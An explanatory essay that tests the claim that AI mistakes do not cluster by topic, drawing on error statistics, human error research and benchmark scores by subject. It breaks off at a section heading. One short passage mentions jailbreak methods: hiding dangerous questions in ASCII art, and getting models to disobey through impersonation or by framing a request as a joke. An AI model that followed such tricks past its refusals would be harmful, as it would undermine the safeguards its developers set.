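# Are AI errors spread evenly across subjects? The evidence and what it means for safety checks

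## The claim that AI mistakes do not cluster by topic

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that writes text. Its developers fit it to an enormous quantity of existing writing, and it can then answer questions, summarise documents, translate and produce software. LLMs make ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date or a slip in algebra, and also mistakes that would be strange coming from any adult. Anyone who relies on an LLM has to decide which of its answers to check. Knowing the subject of a question helps with that decision only if LLMs make mistakes more often in some subjects than in others.

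An LLM builds an answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same question can get different answers. Suppose an answer depends on a single token, and the right token has a probability of 95% and a wrong one 5%. The model will get the question wrong in about one run in twenty. If an operator sets the model to always take the most probable token instead, it will be right on every run. But if the wrong token is more probable, at 60% for example, the same setting makes an intermittent error occur on every run.

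### The essay by Schneier and Sanders

Schneier and Sanders (2025) claim that AI mistakes do not cluster by topic. Their article, *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, appeared in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on 13 January 2025. The two writers, a security technologist and a data scientist, start with human error. People have had millennia to build defences against their own mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers, hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments used in it, and copyediting, double-entry bookkeeping and courts of appeal serve a similar purpose. Schneier and Sanders argue that people can guess fairly well when and where others will go wrong. In their account, people make mistakes at the edge of what they know, and those mistakes cluster, so that one calculus mistake makes others likely. Errors also rise and fall with fatigue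 and distraction. People tend to reveal their ignorance, and someone who is bad at calculus will often answer a calculus question with "I don't know". Schneier and Sanders base this account on life experience, so the research on human error needs to be considered separately.

They argue that LLMs break the pattern because "AI errors come at seemingly random times, without any clustering around particular topics." In their example, a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They add that it will be equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Someone using a model for a business problem therefore has to check both that it understands what makes a product profitable and that it will not forget what money is. People built the old defences for human mistakes, so on this argument society needs new ones.

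"Without any clustering" is a stronger claim than the one in the next sentence, that LLM mistakes tend to be "more evenly distributed", presumably than human ones. The second claim could be true even if LLM mistakes clustered a good deal. If a lawyer gets 2% of legal questions and 90% of calculus questions wrong, and a model gets 3% and 15% wrong, the model's errors are far more evenly spread than the lawyer's. But the model is still five times as likely to be wrong on a calculus question as on a legal one, which a checker would want to know.

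Schneier and Sanders name no study, data set or figure to support their claim that AI mistakes do not cluster by topic. Elsewhere they refer loosely to research. They mention researchers who tested whether LLMs perform better when offered a cash reward or threatened with death, and a group that got dangerous questions past a model's refusals by writing them in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters).

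The claim is supported by examples. Among the first are chatbots that told people to eat rocks and to put glue on pizza. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, writes that these answers caused "collective online mirth". People share such answers because they are absurd, but a wrong integral is not funny, so it does not spread. A collection of errors that reached the public in this way will be full of failures on very easy questions, whatever the true error rates are. It also lacks a denominator, because nobody counted the easy questions that the same chatbots got right.

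Schneier and Sanders also call for two lines of research. The first is to engineer LLMs whose mistakes look more like human mistakes. Developers already use reinforcement learning with human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for responses that human raters like, and could use something similar to penalise unintelligible mistakes more heavily than intelligible ones. The second is to build new systems that catch the mistakes LLMs tend to make. Having a model double-check its own work helps somewhat, although the model may also invent a plausible explanation for an error. Another method, which people would not put up with, is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different Than Human Mistakes* (2025), a short notice from Harvard, quotes these two proposals but omits the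 clustering claim.

Later in the essay, Schneier and Sanders concede that LLMs resemble people in several ways. A small change in the wording of a query can change an LLM's answer completely, but the wording of an opinion poll also drastically affects people's answers. LLMs seem biased towards the words that were most common in their training data, and may guess "America" when the question is about somewhere more exotic. Schneier and Sanders suggest this could be a machine version of the availability heuristic, the human habit of going by whatever comes to mind first. Some LLMs lose track of the middle of a long document. Some of the best ways of getting an LLM to disobey its developers are old confidence tricks, such as pretending to be someone else or saying the request is only a joke.

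These concessions are hard to reconcile with the sentence about clustering. If a model falls back on familiar place names, its errors will cluster around unfamiliar places. If it loses information from the middle of a long document, it will fail more often on questions about the middle than on questions about the beginning. A checker could identify both groups of questions in advance, even though neither is a school subject. The essay's closing advice, to confine AI decision-making to applications that suit its actual abilities, also makes sense only if those abilities differ from one application to another.

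The claim lost its qualifiers as others repeated it. Hackaday's *AI Mistakes Are Different, and That's a Problem* (2025) repeated it to a readership of hobbyist engineers on 25 January and credited the essay. One reader commented that LLMs were fine for standard code and short functions but failed on anything unusual or long, which is anecdotal evidence of clustering. A blog post from United Nations University went further than Hackaday and stated as fact that AI mistakes "appear randomly across all subjects". Its reference list contains the essay and three papers. Judging by their titles, the papers concern sensitivity to prompts, decision heuristics in the older model GPT-3.5, and recall of material from the prompt, and none is about error rates by subject.

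### Four claims in one

The sentence about calculus and cabbages is a sentence about topics, since calculus and goats belong to different ones. It is also about difficulty, because most people find the calculus hard and nobody is unsure what goats eat. Around it stand remarks on inconsistency and on confidence. The essay thus runs together four claims that need separate evidence:

1. Error rates are equal across topics.
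2. Errors do not follow what people find hard.
3. Errors vary from run to run, so that the same model answers the same question rightly on one run and wrongly on another.
4. Errors come without a sign of doubt.

Any one of these four claims can be true while the other three are false. For example, a system might get 5% of questions wrong in every subject, always the 5% that people find hardest. It might also miss the same questions on every run and begin each wrong answer with "I am not sure". Its error rates would then be equal across topics, but the other three claims would be false.

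A system might fail only on questions about the calendar. Such a system might be as likely to get wrong which day follows Tuesday as the date of Easter in 1743, repeat each wrong answer word for word, and attach a warning every time. Within that one subject, its errors would be unrelated to what people find hard. A second system might solve everything except difficult calculus problems, which it gets wrong on about half of its runs, always admitting doubt. Its errors would vary between runs but have none of the other three properties. A third system might give the same wrong answers to those problems on every run, in the tone it uses for correct answers. Its errors would have only one of the four properties, the lack of any sign of doubt.

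*AIs are only human*, an article in the defence trade publication Defence Connect, pairs failures of AI systems with human parallels. According to the article, a system performs worse the further a query lies from its training distribution, the range of material it learned from, and often does so without warning. The human parallel is a specialist facing a case unlike anything in their experience. On this view, errors come without a sign of doubt but cluster in a region that someone could in principle identify. Schneier and Sanders agree that errors come without a sign of doubt, but they reject the claim that errors cluster.

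The word "cluster" can be confusing here because researchers also use it to describe mistakes of a similar kind. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared synthetic LLM errors in mathematics with authentic human ones by representing each error as a point in an abstract space, with similar errors close together. The LLM errors formed tight, well-separated clumps, with a silhouette score of 0.518 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean cleaner separation. The human errors scored lower and were more spread out. Within this one subject, the LLM errors were repetitive and predictable while the human errors were idiosyncratic, which is nearly the reverse of the contrast in the essay. Synthetic errors may be more uniform than those that models make in ordinary use, so the size of the difference should be treated with some caution.

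*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted errors on grid puzzles into seven cognitive categories. The LLMs' errors were spread across these categories in a human-like pattern, although an LLM also did the sorting. This is some evidence against weirdness. However, both papers study how answers go wrong, and neither compares error rates on calculus questions with error rates on questions about goats.

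### What an even spread would be

For that comparison some notation helps. Write q_i for the share of runs in which a model answers question i wrongly, and divide all the questions into K topics. The error rate of topic k, written r_k, is the average of q_i over the questions in that topic. The spread of errors is even when all of these rates are equal:

r_1 = r_2 = … = r_K

If errors are spread evenly across topics, knowing a question's topic does not help predict whether an AI will get it wrong. Errors are clustered when the error rate is much higher in some identifiable group of questions than in others. That group may be defined by topic or by something else.

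Two of the other claims also concern q_i. Whether errors follow human difficulty depends on how q_i changes with the share of people who get question i wrong. Errors vary between runs wherever q_i is strictly between 0 and 1. Testing the claim about doubt also requires measuring the confidence the model expresses, to see whether it is lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

The r_k are underlying error rates, and measured rates vary around them by chance. With 100 questions per topic and a true rate of 5% in every topic, one topic can easily show 2% and another 8%. So unequal scores on a small test are weak evidence of clustering.

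Whether errors look evenly spread also depends on how finely one divides the topics. Suppose a model gets 5% of history questions and 5% of mathematics questions wrong. Splitting the mathematics questions into equal halves could show a 1% error rate in arithmetic and 9% in calculus. Merging topics can hide such differences but can't create them, so a finding of evenness holds only down to the finest division tested. If each question is its own topic, errors are evenly spread only when every question carries the same risk of error, a condition hardly any real system could meet.

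Sometimes it is more useful to group questions by another trait, such as obscurity, than by subject. Suppose an AI has an error rate of 5% in each of ten subjects. Within every subject, 90% of the questions are about familiar things, and the AI gets 1% of those wrong. The other 10% are about obscure things, and it gets 41% of those wrong (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%). A table of scores by subject would show no differences, but someone who could recognise obscure questions would know where about four fifths of the errors were.

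Errors are even if they occur at similar rates across a chosen set of categories. "Random" and "unpredictable" describe different properties, although all three words tend to appear together in this debate. Each spin of a tilted roulette wheel is random, but some numbers come up more often than others. The errors in a misprinted multiplication table are not random, because the same entries are always wrong, but they may be spread evenly across the rows. Whether they are unpredictable depends on the reader. A pupil who has just opened the book cannot guess which entries are wrong, while one who worked through it last year already knows.

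### Three invented systems

Three invented systems put numbers on these distinctions. Each answers questions from ten equally common topics, and each gets 5% of all questions wrong.

System A gets 5% of its answers wrong in every topic, independently on each run, so every question has a 5% chance of a wrong answer each time someone asks it. System B gets 0.5% wrong in nine of the ten topics and 45.5% wrong in the tenth, also independently on each run. Its average error rate is also 5%, since (9 × 0.5% + 45.5%) / 10 = 5%. In every topic, System C gets the same 5% of questions wrong on every run and always gets the other 95% right.

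Now suppose that a user catches one mistake. How likely is another question on the same topic to fail? The mistake is itself evidence about the topic, because errors come disproportionately from topics with high error rates. With equally common topics, the probability that a given error came from topic k is r_k divided by the sum of all the rates. A further question on topic k fails with probability r_k. Multiplying the two and adding over the topics gives

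P(another error on the same topic | one error) = Σ r_k² / Σ r_k

After one mistake, the chance that System A gets a second question on the same topic wrong is 10 × 0.05² / 0.5, or 5%. This is the same as its overall error rate, so the user learns nothing about the topic from one mistake. For System B the chance is (9 × 0.005² + 0.455²) / 0.5, or about 41%, because 91% of its errors come from the bad topic. For System C it is again 5%, provided the second question differs from the first.

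| System | Error rate in nine topics | Error rate in the tenth | After one error: a different question on the same topic fails | After one error: the same question fails again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 0.5% | 45.5% | 41% | 41% |
| C | 5% | 5% | about 5% | 100% |

The formula can also be written as the average error rate, plus the variance of the rates divided by that average. The second term is zero only when all the rates are equal. Schneier and Sanders observe that people who make one calculus mistake tend to make others. In this setting, that observation is equivalent to saying that error rates differ between topics.

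Clustering as strong as B's would be hard to overlook, because two errors picked at random from B's output fall in the same topic 83% of the time, compared with 10% for A. A and C are harder to tell apart. If a tester asks each question only once, both systems will get about 95% right in every topic, however many questions the test contains. The difference appears only when the tester asks the same questions again. This difference matters because a check that works well on one system may be useless on the other.

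A commenter on the Hackaday article described LLMs as something like Systems A and C combined. The commenter imagined a program with a random number generator that occasionally makes it produce the worst possible output. The program also does this whenever the hash of the input, a number that a fixed formula computes from the text, ends in a couple of zeros. The random number generator behaves like System A, while the hash behaves like System C because the same text always yields the same number. A question that fails because of its hash therefore fails every time, though nobody could tell from reading it that it would.

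Some evidence that errors concentrate on particular questions predates the essay. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined how 37 LLMs answered MMLU-Pro, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) of more than 12,000 multiple-choice problems. All 37 models got the same 160 problems wrong. Independent chance cannot explain this, because even if each model had independently missed a random half of the problems, the expected number missed by all of them would be far below one. The models also tended to agree on which wrong answer to choose. If they had picked at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn roughly 23% of them. The actual shares ranged from about 23% to 100%.

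Some of the test questions were flawed, which explains part of this agreement and means that 160 overstates the number of genuine shared mistakes. The comparison is between different models, not repeated runs of one model, so it does not establish that any single model behaves like System C. It does count against System A as a description of real LLMs, because in System A every question is equally likely to be answered wrongly.

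## How human errors cluster, and where they do not

Teachers see errors cluster when they mark exams. For example, a pupil who cannot add fractions will rarely solve equations that contain them. Researchers described this pattern mathematically in the twentieth century, and their work is the best support for what Schneier and Sanders say about people.

### Knowledge comes in an order

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman described an ideal test, now called a perfect Guttman scale. Its questions run from easy to hard, and anyone who gets a question right also gets all the easier ones right. Five questions have 32 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, but only six can occur on a perfect Guttman scale: none right, the easiest right, the two easiest right, and so on up to all five. Someone who misses the second question will therefore also miss the third, fourth and fifth.

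Real people are less tidy, so item response theory, the family of statistical models behind many modern exams, replaces Guttman's certainties with probabilities. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, each person has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and

P(wrong answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − b))

A person whose ability equals the difficulty of a question fails it half the time. Suppose half of a class has an ability of 2 and the other half −2, and the teacher sets an easy question (b = −1) and a hard one (b = 1). The strong pupils fail the easy question 5% of the time and the hard one 27% of the time. The weak pupils fail the easy question 73% of the time and the hard one 95% of the time. A pupil picked at random therefore has a 61% chance of failing the hard question. If the teacher learns that the pupil failed the easy question, that probability rises to 91%, because the pupil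 is almost certainly one of the weak ones.

The clustering in this example comes entirely from differences between pupils. If the teacher already knew a pupil's ability, seeing the pupil fail the easy question would not change the teacher's forecast for the hard one. One person's errors cluster by topic only if that person's ability differs between topics. It usually does. Most lawyers, for example, know more law than calculus.

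Knowledge space theory, which the mathematicians Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne founded in the 1980s, orders skills by their prerequisites instead of assuming that all questions lie on a single line from easy to hard. Suppose that subtraction and multiplication both require addition, and that long division requires all three. Four skills allow 16 combinations of what a pupil can and cannot do, but only six satisfy these prerequisites. A pupil who can't multiply will also fail at long division, but may or may not be able to subtract.

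### One wrong rule, many wrong answers

Some pupils have learned a wrong rule. For example, a pupil may believe that subtraction means taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column. Given 642 − 385, the pupil takes 2 from 5 and writes 3, takes 4 from 8 and writes 4, then takes 3 from 6 and writes 3, getting 343 instead of 257. The same pupil gets 687 − 345 right because no column requires borrowing. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, called such faulty rules "bugs" and presented a computer system for identifying the misconceptions behind a pupil's mistakes.

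Brown and VanLehn (1980) explain in *Repair Theory* that someone who knows a pupil's bug can predict which problems the pupil will get wrong and even the digits of the wrong answers. They counted a bug as real only if it reproduced the pupil's answers to an entire test, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. By then their group had analysed the subtraction work of thousands of pupils and was finding few new bugs.

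A bug can be hard to detect from a student's answers. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that his arithmetic errors were random. At first the researchers thought so too. In fact, whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. In one word problem, a family had driven 2,975 miles and had 1,828 to go. He knew to add the numbers, but got 3,191 instead of 4,803. Working from the right, he wrote 1 for 5 + 8 = 13, 9 for 7 + 2, 1 for 9 + 8 = 17, and 3 for 2 + 1. The teacher, who saw only the final answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well. He made the same error in multiplication, where he worked out 8 × 6 as 48 and wrote down the 4.

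This boy's errors clustered around columns with a carry, which turn up in several topics. A table of his scores by topic would have shown weakness in addition, word problems and multiplication, and a teacher might have given him extra lessons in all three. His errors were also similar to the fixed errors of System C, because he would probably have given the same wrong answer to the same sum the next day.

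Brown and VanLehn also tried to explain why pupils develop particular bugs. In their theory, a pupil who has forgotten or never learned part of a procedure gets stuck, for instance when borrowing from a zero, and improvises a patch. In nearly all cases the resulting procedure differs only slightly from the correct one. They required their theory not to generate "star-bugs", procedures so absurd that expert diagnosticians agree no pupil would follow them. On this evidence, children's systematic errors in arithmetic are much less weird than the claim that cabbages eat goats.

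However, the theory covers only some of the children. In *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, Orey and Burton (1992) note that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors had failed on about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children may have had bugs that nobody had catalogued, or switched rules halfway through a test. Others may have been careless.

### Haste, fatigue and badly placed signals

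Human errors also cluster by circumstance. Engineers who run nuclear plants and railways use human reliability analysis to estimate how often an operator will get a task wrong. One common method starts with a basic error probability for the task and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. As an invented example, suppose an operator normally misreads a gauge once in 1,000 readings. If time pressure multiplies that rate by five and tiredness doubles it again, a tired operator under time pressure would misread one reading in 100.

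HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists distraction, time pressure, workload, morale and noise among the conditions that determine how likely such failures are. It also warns companies against quoting precise probabilities of human failure without documenting their source. The direction of these effects is therefore better established than their size.

Reason (2000) wrote in *Human error* that mishaps tend to fall into recurrent patterns because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. In British railway studies that he describes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of a later book, a small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases in which drivers passed a red signal. The visibility and position of those signals were probably more to blame than any group of careless drivers.

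Stress is less consistently linked to errors. In *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, 189 volunteers wrote down their absent-minded errors for a week. They recorded 6.4 each on average, and those who felt more stressed did not record more. The study compared different people and counted only the errors they noticed, so it doesn't show whether the same person makes more errors when they are more stressed.

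These conditions can make errors more likely on any topic. A tired nurse, for example, is more likely to misread a label whether the drug is an antibiotic or a painkiller.

### Slips and lapses

Reason distinguishes mistakes, where the plan was inadequate, from slips and lapses, where the plan was adequate but the person failed to carry it out. Lapses are failures of memory. A junior doctor who does not know that patients with kidney disease need a different dose of a certain antibiotic makes a mistake. A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 makes a slip.

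Mistakes come from missing knowledge or from applying a rule that does not suit the case, so they fit the essay's account of errors at the edge of what someone knows. Slips happen mostly in familiar surroundings, during well-practised tasks that people do largely automatically. About 40% of absent-minded slips are what Reason calls strong habit intrusions, in which attention wanders and a familiar routine replaces the intended one. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, killing six people. He normally drove that route in a single-decker, and told the inquest it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker.

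The driver knew how high a double-decker is, so more lessons on the subject would not have helped him. HSE says more generally that training is the key to avoiding mistakes but cannot eliminate slips and lapses. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, likewise says that even the most skilled and experienced people are susceptible to slips and lapses.

People can also fail very easy questions. In a children's game that Reason describes, one child asks another a series of questions whose answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, and then asks what the white of an egg is called. The vast majority of people say "yolk".

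Slips still follow patterns. They are more likely when a person is distracted or preoccupied, or when something in a routine has changed, and the person usually does whatever they do most often in that setting. An observer who knew all this could often tell when a slip was likely. Knowing the subject would help much less, because the same lapse of attention can cause a mistake in a calculus exam or in making tea.

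### Experts who disagree with one another and with themselves

Professional judgments vary in ways that neither ignorance nor obvious slips explain. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call variation among judgments that should agree "noise", as when two doctors give identical patients different diagnoses. Kahneman became interested in the subject while working with an insurance company. In remarks quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), he says the company wrote realistic descriptions of routine cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and about 50 underwriters priced each one.

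The measure was the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' prices, divided by their average. If one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another $10,500, the difference is 10%, which is about what executives expected. The measured figure was 55%, as Kahneman says in Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*. Prices of $7,250 and $12,750 differ by that much. Criminal sentences varied by a similar proportion in a study that Sibony and Sunstein cite in their summary of *Noise*. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

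Noise does not measure how often judgments are wrong, because nobody knows the right price or the right sentence. But two very different prices for the same risk cannot both be right. Sibony and Sunstein trace the variation to three sources: some judges are harsher than others overall, each judge has their own pattern of being harsher on certain kinds of case, and the same judge varies from day to day. Only the last resembles the variation between runs of a language model.

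Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) measured that last kind directly in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, using pairs of prints with known right answers. They gave 72 examiners 25 pairs each that the same examiners had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them they had seen the pairs before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same person and 90.1% of their decisions that they did not. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive".

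The examiners repeated their errors less often than their decisions in general. When they had wrongly ruled out a matching pair, they did so again only 30% of the time. None of the four false matches in the retest data recurred, but four is too few to conclude much. These 72 examiners had originally ruled out 8.8% of matching pairs wrongly. If every matching pair had carried the same risk on every occasion, as in System A, roughly 9% of those errors would have recurred. In System C, all of them would have, so the examiners fall between the two. Ulery and colleagues also found that the inconsistency was concentrated on particular pairs of prints, and that examiners were less consistent on comparisons they rated as difficult. Within this one narrow subject, then, errors and changed decisions were concentrated on hard items, and examiners' own difficulty ratings gave some warning of them.

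### How often people admit that they do not know

United Nations University goes further than the essay on human doubt, writing that humans usually know when they are out of their depth. Surveys of medical staff support a weaker version. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, trainee anaesthetists answered 13 questions about establishing that a patient is brain-dead. They got 80.9% right and chose "I do not know" for only 4.4% of their answers, so most of their failures were wrong answers rather than admissions of ignorance. Half of them were confident in at least one wrong answer, but the answers they were confident in were still right more often, at 90.8% compared with 63.3% for the rest.

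On average these trainees were less confident than they should have been. On harder questions, people tend to be overconfident instead, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* found it among nurses working through simulated cases, who were also worse at telling their right judgments from their wrong ones when the task was hard. *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* found the same effect in answers to general-knowledge questions. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, clinicians did badly on questions about statistics and were confident in their correct and incorrect answers alike.

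This weakens the claim that people show doubt when they don't know something. Their doubts are informative, but least reliable on difficult questions, where knowledge errors are most common. A patient who relies on the doctor to say "I'm not sure" will miss many of the errors.

### What the old safeguards assume

Some traditional defences against human error target particular topics, as one might expect if those errors cluster by topic. Licensing exams test whether people know a subject before they can practise it, and family doctors refer patients with unusual heart rhythms to cardiologists. Most of the safeguards that Schneier and Sanders list, however, do not target particular topics.

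| Safeguard | Error it guards against | When people apply it | Relies on clustering by topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the surgical site | Operating on the wrong limb | Before the operation, however expert the surgeon | No |
| Counting instruments | Leaving one inside the patient | As a routine part of surgery | No |
| Rotating casino dealers | Errors from tiredness or boredom | After a set time at the table | No, on clustering in time |
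| Double-entry bookkeeping | Wrong or missing figures | For every transaction | No |
| Licensing exams | Gaps in knowledge | Before someone starts work in a field | Yes |
| Referral to a specialist | Gaps in knowledge | When a case falls outside the person's field | Yes |

A surgeon who cuts into the wrong leg does so because of a slip, a lapse or muddled communication, not because they can't tell left from right. Staff routinely mark the surgical site and count instruments to guard against errors of this kind, because nobody can tell in advance which operation will go wrong. These checks depend on knowing what form the error will take. Counting instruments, for example, will not reveal a wrong diagnosis. *Current issues in patient safety in surgery* similarly distinguishes choosing an inappropriate method of care from carrying out an appropriate one badly.

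Double-entry bookkeeping is more general, and works for sales, wages and rent alike. A clerk records each transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another, and the two totals must agree. If the clerk enters $540 correctly on one side and $450 on the other, the books are out by $90. Swapping two neighbouring digits always produces a difference divisible by nine, so a difference like this suggests that kind of slip. The method fails when the clerk makes the same error on both sides, or chooses the wrong account through ignorance of the rules, because the totals still agree.

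Employers usually hire people for work they know, which removes much of the topic clustering before these safeguards come into play. Suppose an accountant makes slips on 0.5% of questions in any subject, and ignorance causes errors on another 0.5% of questions in accounting and 60% in organic chemistry. Across both subjects, her errors are extremely clustered in chemistry, and almost all of them come from ignorance. At work, where she answers only accounting questions, half of her errors are slips. Human errors of knowledge therefore cluster strongly by topic, while slips do so much less, and the contrast with AI depends heavily on which kind of error is being compared.

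## Error rates from one subject to another

A benchmark that labels its questions by subject can show whether a model errs equally often in each one. MMLU, an early example, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports results for GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-3 got 69% right on US foreign policy but only 26% on college chemistry, where random guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. In one example, GPT-3 could state the order of operations but failed to apply it, giving 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2.

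GPT-3's errors therefore clustered by subject, though probably less than a specialist's do. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that, unlike human professionals, GPT-3 did not excel at any single subject. Its results contradict the claim that LLM errors don't cluster at all, but they fit Schneier and Sanders's weaker claim that LLM errors are more evenly distributed than human ones.

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) found smaller differences in GPT-3's free writing. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, they gave GPT-3 the opening sentences of news articles on about a dozen topics and had it write the next paragraph. Ten readers marked each paragraph for faults such as contradictions, repetition and bad arithmetic. The share of the text they marked did not differ significantly between most topics, but it was higher in technical ones such as technology and health than in style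 and art.

This is weaker evidence of evenness than it may seem. The comparison used only 206 paragraphs, roughly 16 per topic, so it could have revealed only a large difference. The readers were also laypeople, who can spot a contradiction in any article but may miss a false statement about medicine. When Dou and colleagues rechecked a sample of the readers' marks from GPT-3's cleanest setting, they estimated that only 48% were real errors. If false marks are spread evenly across topics, they make error rates look more even than they are.

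### Scores of recent models

Models have improved greatly since then, but their scores still differ from subject to subject. *IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 43,282 questions about seven industries. *Xpertbench* (2026) scores models on professional tasks using lists of criteria, *LiveK12Bench* (2026) tests them on school examinations, and *SciPredict* (2026) tests them on predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments.

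| Test | Model | Lowest-scoring subject | Highest-scoring subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-6-sol | Metallurgy, 78.3% | Electric power, 87.6% |
| *Xpertbench* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Engineering and applied sciences, 37.3% | Humanities and social sciences, 69.0% |
| *LiveK12Bench* | Gemini 3 Pro | Chemistry, 79.4% | Biology, 90.7% |
| *SciPredict* | Claude Opus 4.5 | Chemistry, 22.9% | Physics, 32.3% |
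| *SciPredict* | Gemini 3 Pro | Physics, 26.3% | Chemistry, 28.4% |

The tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so only the scores within a row are comparable.

Gaps like these affect decisions in professional work. On *Xpertbench*, GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% in finance, the best result of any model, but no model scored above 65.5% in law. A firm that likes GPT-5.4's financial analysis should expect worse results if it starts using the model for contracts. The scores measure how well an answer met the criteria, so 65.5% does not mean that a third of the legal answers were wrong. Law was also a weak subject for models from 2024. In MMLU-Pro results that *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reproduces, Claude 3 Opus got 53.5% right in law and 76.3% in psychology.

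Even a single score for law may hide differences within the subject, for example between a supreme court's famous decisions and those of a county court.

No subject is consistently the weakest. *BLUEX v2* (2026) tested 21 models on Brazilian university entrance exams, and their average score was lowest in mathematics, at 7.29 out of 10, compared with 8.52 in philosophy. On the school exams of *LiveK12Bench*, however, Gemini 3 Pro did better in mathematics (88.3%) than in chemistry. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a test of everyday knowledge, all 30 models missed the same 4.2% of the questions. These included one about the colour of the label on a Belgian beer, but none about mathematics.

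The mathematics questions differ from test to test, and which subject a model does best in can also depend on the scoring method. Gemini 3 Pro's most accurate school subject was biology, but its overall exam score on the benchmark was lower in biology (78.6) than in mathematics (90.3).

### What chance alone would produce

How much scores differ by chance depends on the number of questions. If a model's true accuracy in a subject is p and the test has n questions on that subject, the score will typically miss p by about one standard error:

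standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy.

In *SciPredict*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got 27.33% right overall, but Opus's accuracy appears to vary by subject while Gemini's appears even. The published percentages imply that there were about 100 questions each in chemistry and physics. At 27% accuracy, a score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 6.3 points. The gap of about 9.5 points between Opus's physics and chemistry scores is only 1.5 standard errors. If Opus's true accuracy were the same in both subjects, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The results therefore do not establish that Opus's accuracy is less even than Gemini's.

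*SciPredict* gives a margin of only one or two points for most of these scores. Those margins appear to reflect repeated runs on the same questions, and repeating 100 questions doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from asking so few.

The industrial benchmark is large enough for a stricter test. GPT-6-sol's aerospace score covers only the questions in Chinese, so the calculation below uses the other six sectors. The model scored 82.4% across those six, and the last column shows how many standard errors each sector's score is from that figure.

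| Sector | Questions | Score | Standard error (points) | Distance from 82.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 6,872 | 87.6% | 0.46 | +11.3 |
| Automotive | 4,755 | 84.2% | 0.55 | +3.3 |
| Rail transit | 2,807 | 82.5% | 0.72 | +0.1 |
| Petroleum | 7,247 | 81.3% | 0.45 | −2.5 |
| Chemical | 7,001 | 81.1% | 0.46 | −2.8 |
| Metallurgy | 6,870 | 78.3% | 0.46 | −8.8 |

The standard deviation of the six scores is 3.1 points, and chance alone would produce about 0.5.

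The formula assumes that every question is a separate trial, but Wang and colleagues drew up to four questions from each source passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage's subject may miss all four. In the worst case, where all four answers are always right or wrong together, the standard errors would double. Electric power and metallurgy would still be more than four standard errors from the average, but the other four sectors would no longer stand out. About a quarter of the questions earned partial credit, which can only make the spread due to chance smaller than the formula gives. So GPT-6-sol's error rate does differ between sectors on this test.

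However, the differences are too small for one mistake to be a useful warning. If the six sectors were equally common, GPT-6-sol's average error rate would be 17.5%. After one error, the chance of another in the same sector would be 18.0%, by the formula used earlier for Systems A, B and C. For System B, the risk rose from 5% to 41%.

Someone who already has the benchmark's results can do better, because GPT-6-sol is about 1.7 times as likely to err on metallurgy as on electric power. Better models make fewer errors in both sectors, but that ratio has not shrunk. Across all 18 models, the average error rate was 24.1% in electric power and 40.5% in metallurgy, which is also a ratio of about 1.7. The gap between the sectors was 16.4 points on average, compared with 9.2 for GPT-6-sol.

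### AA-Omniscience

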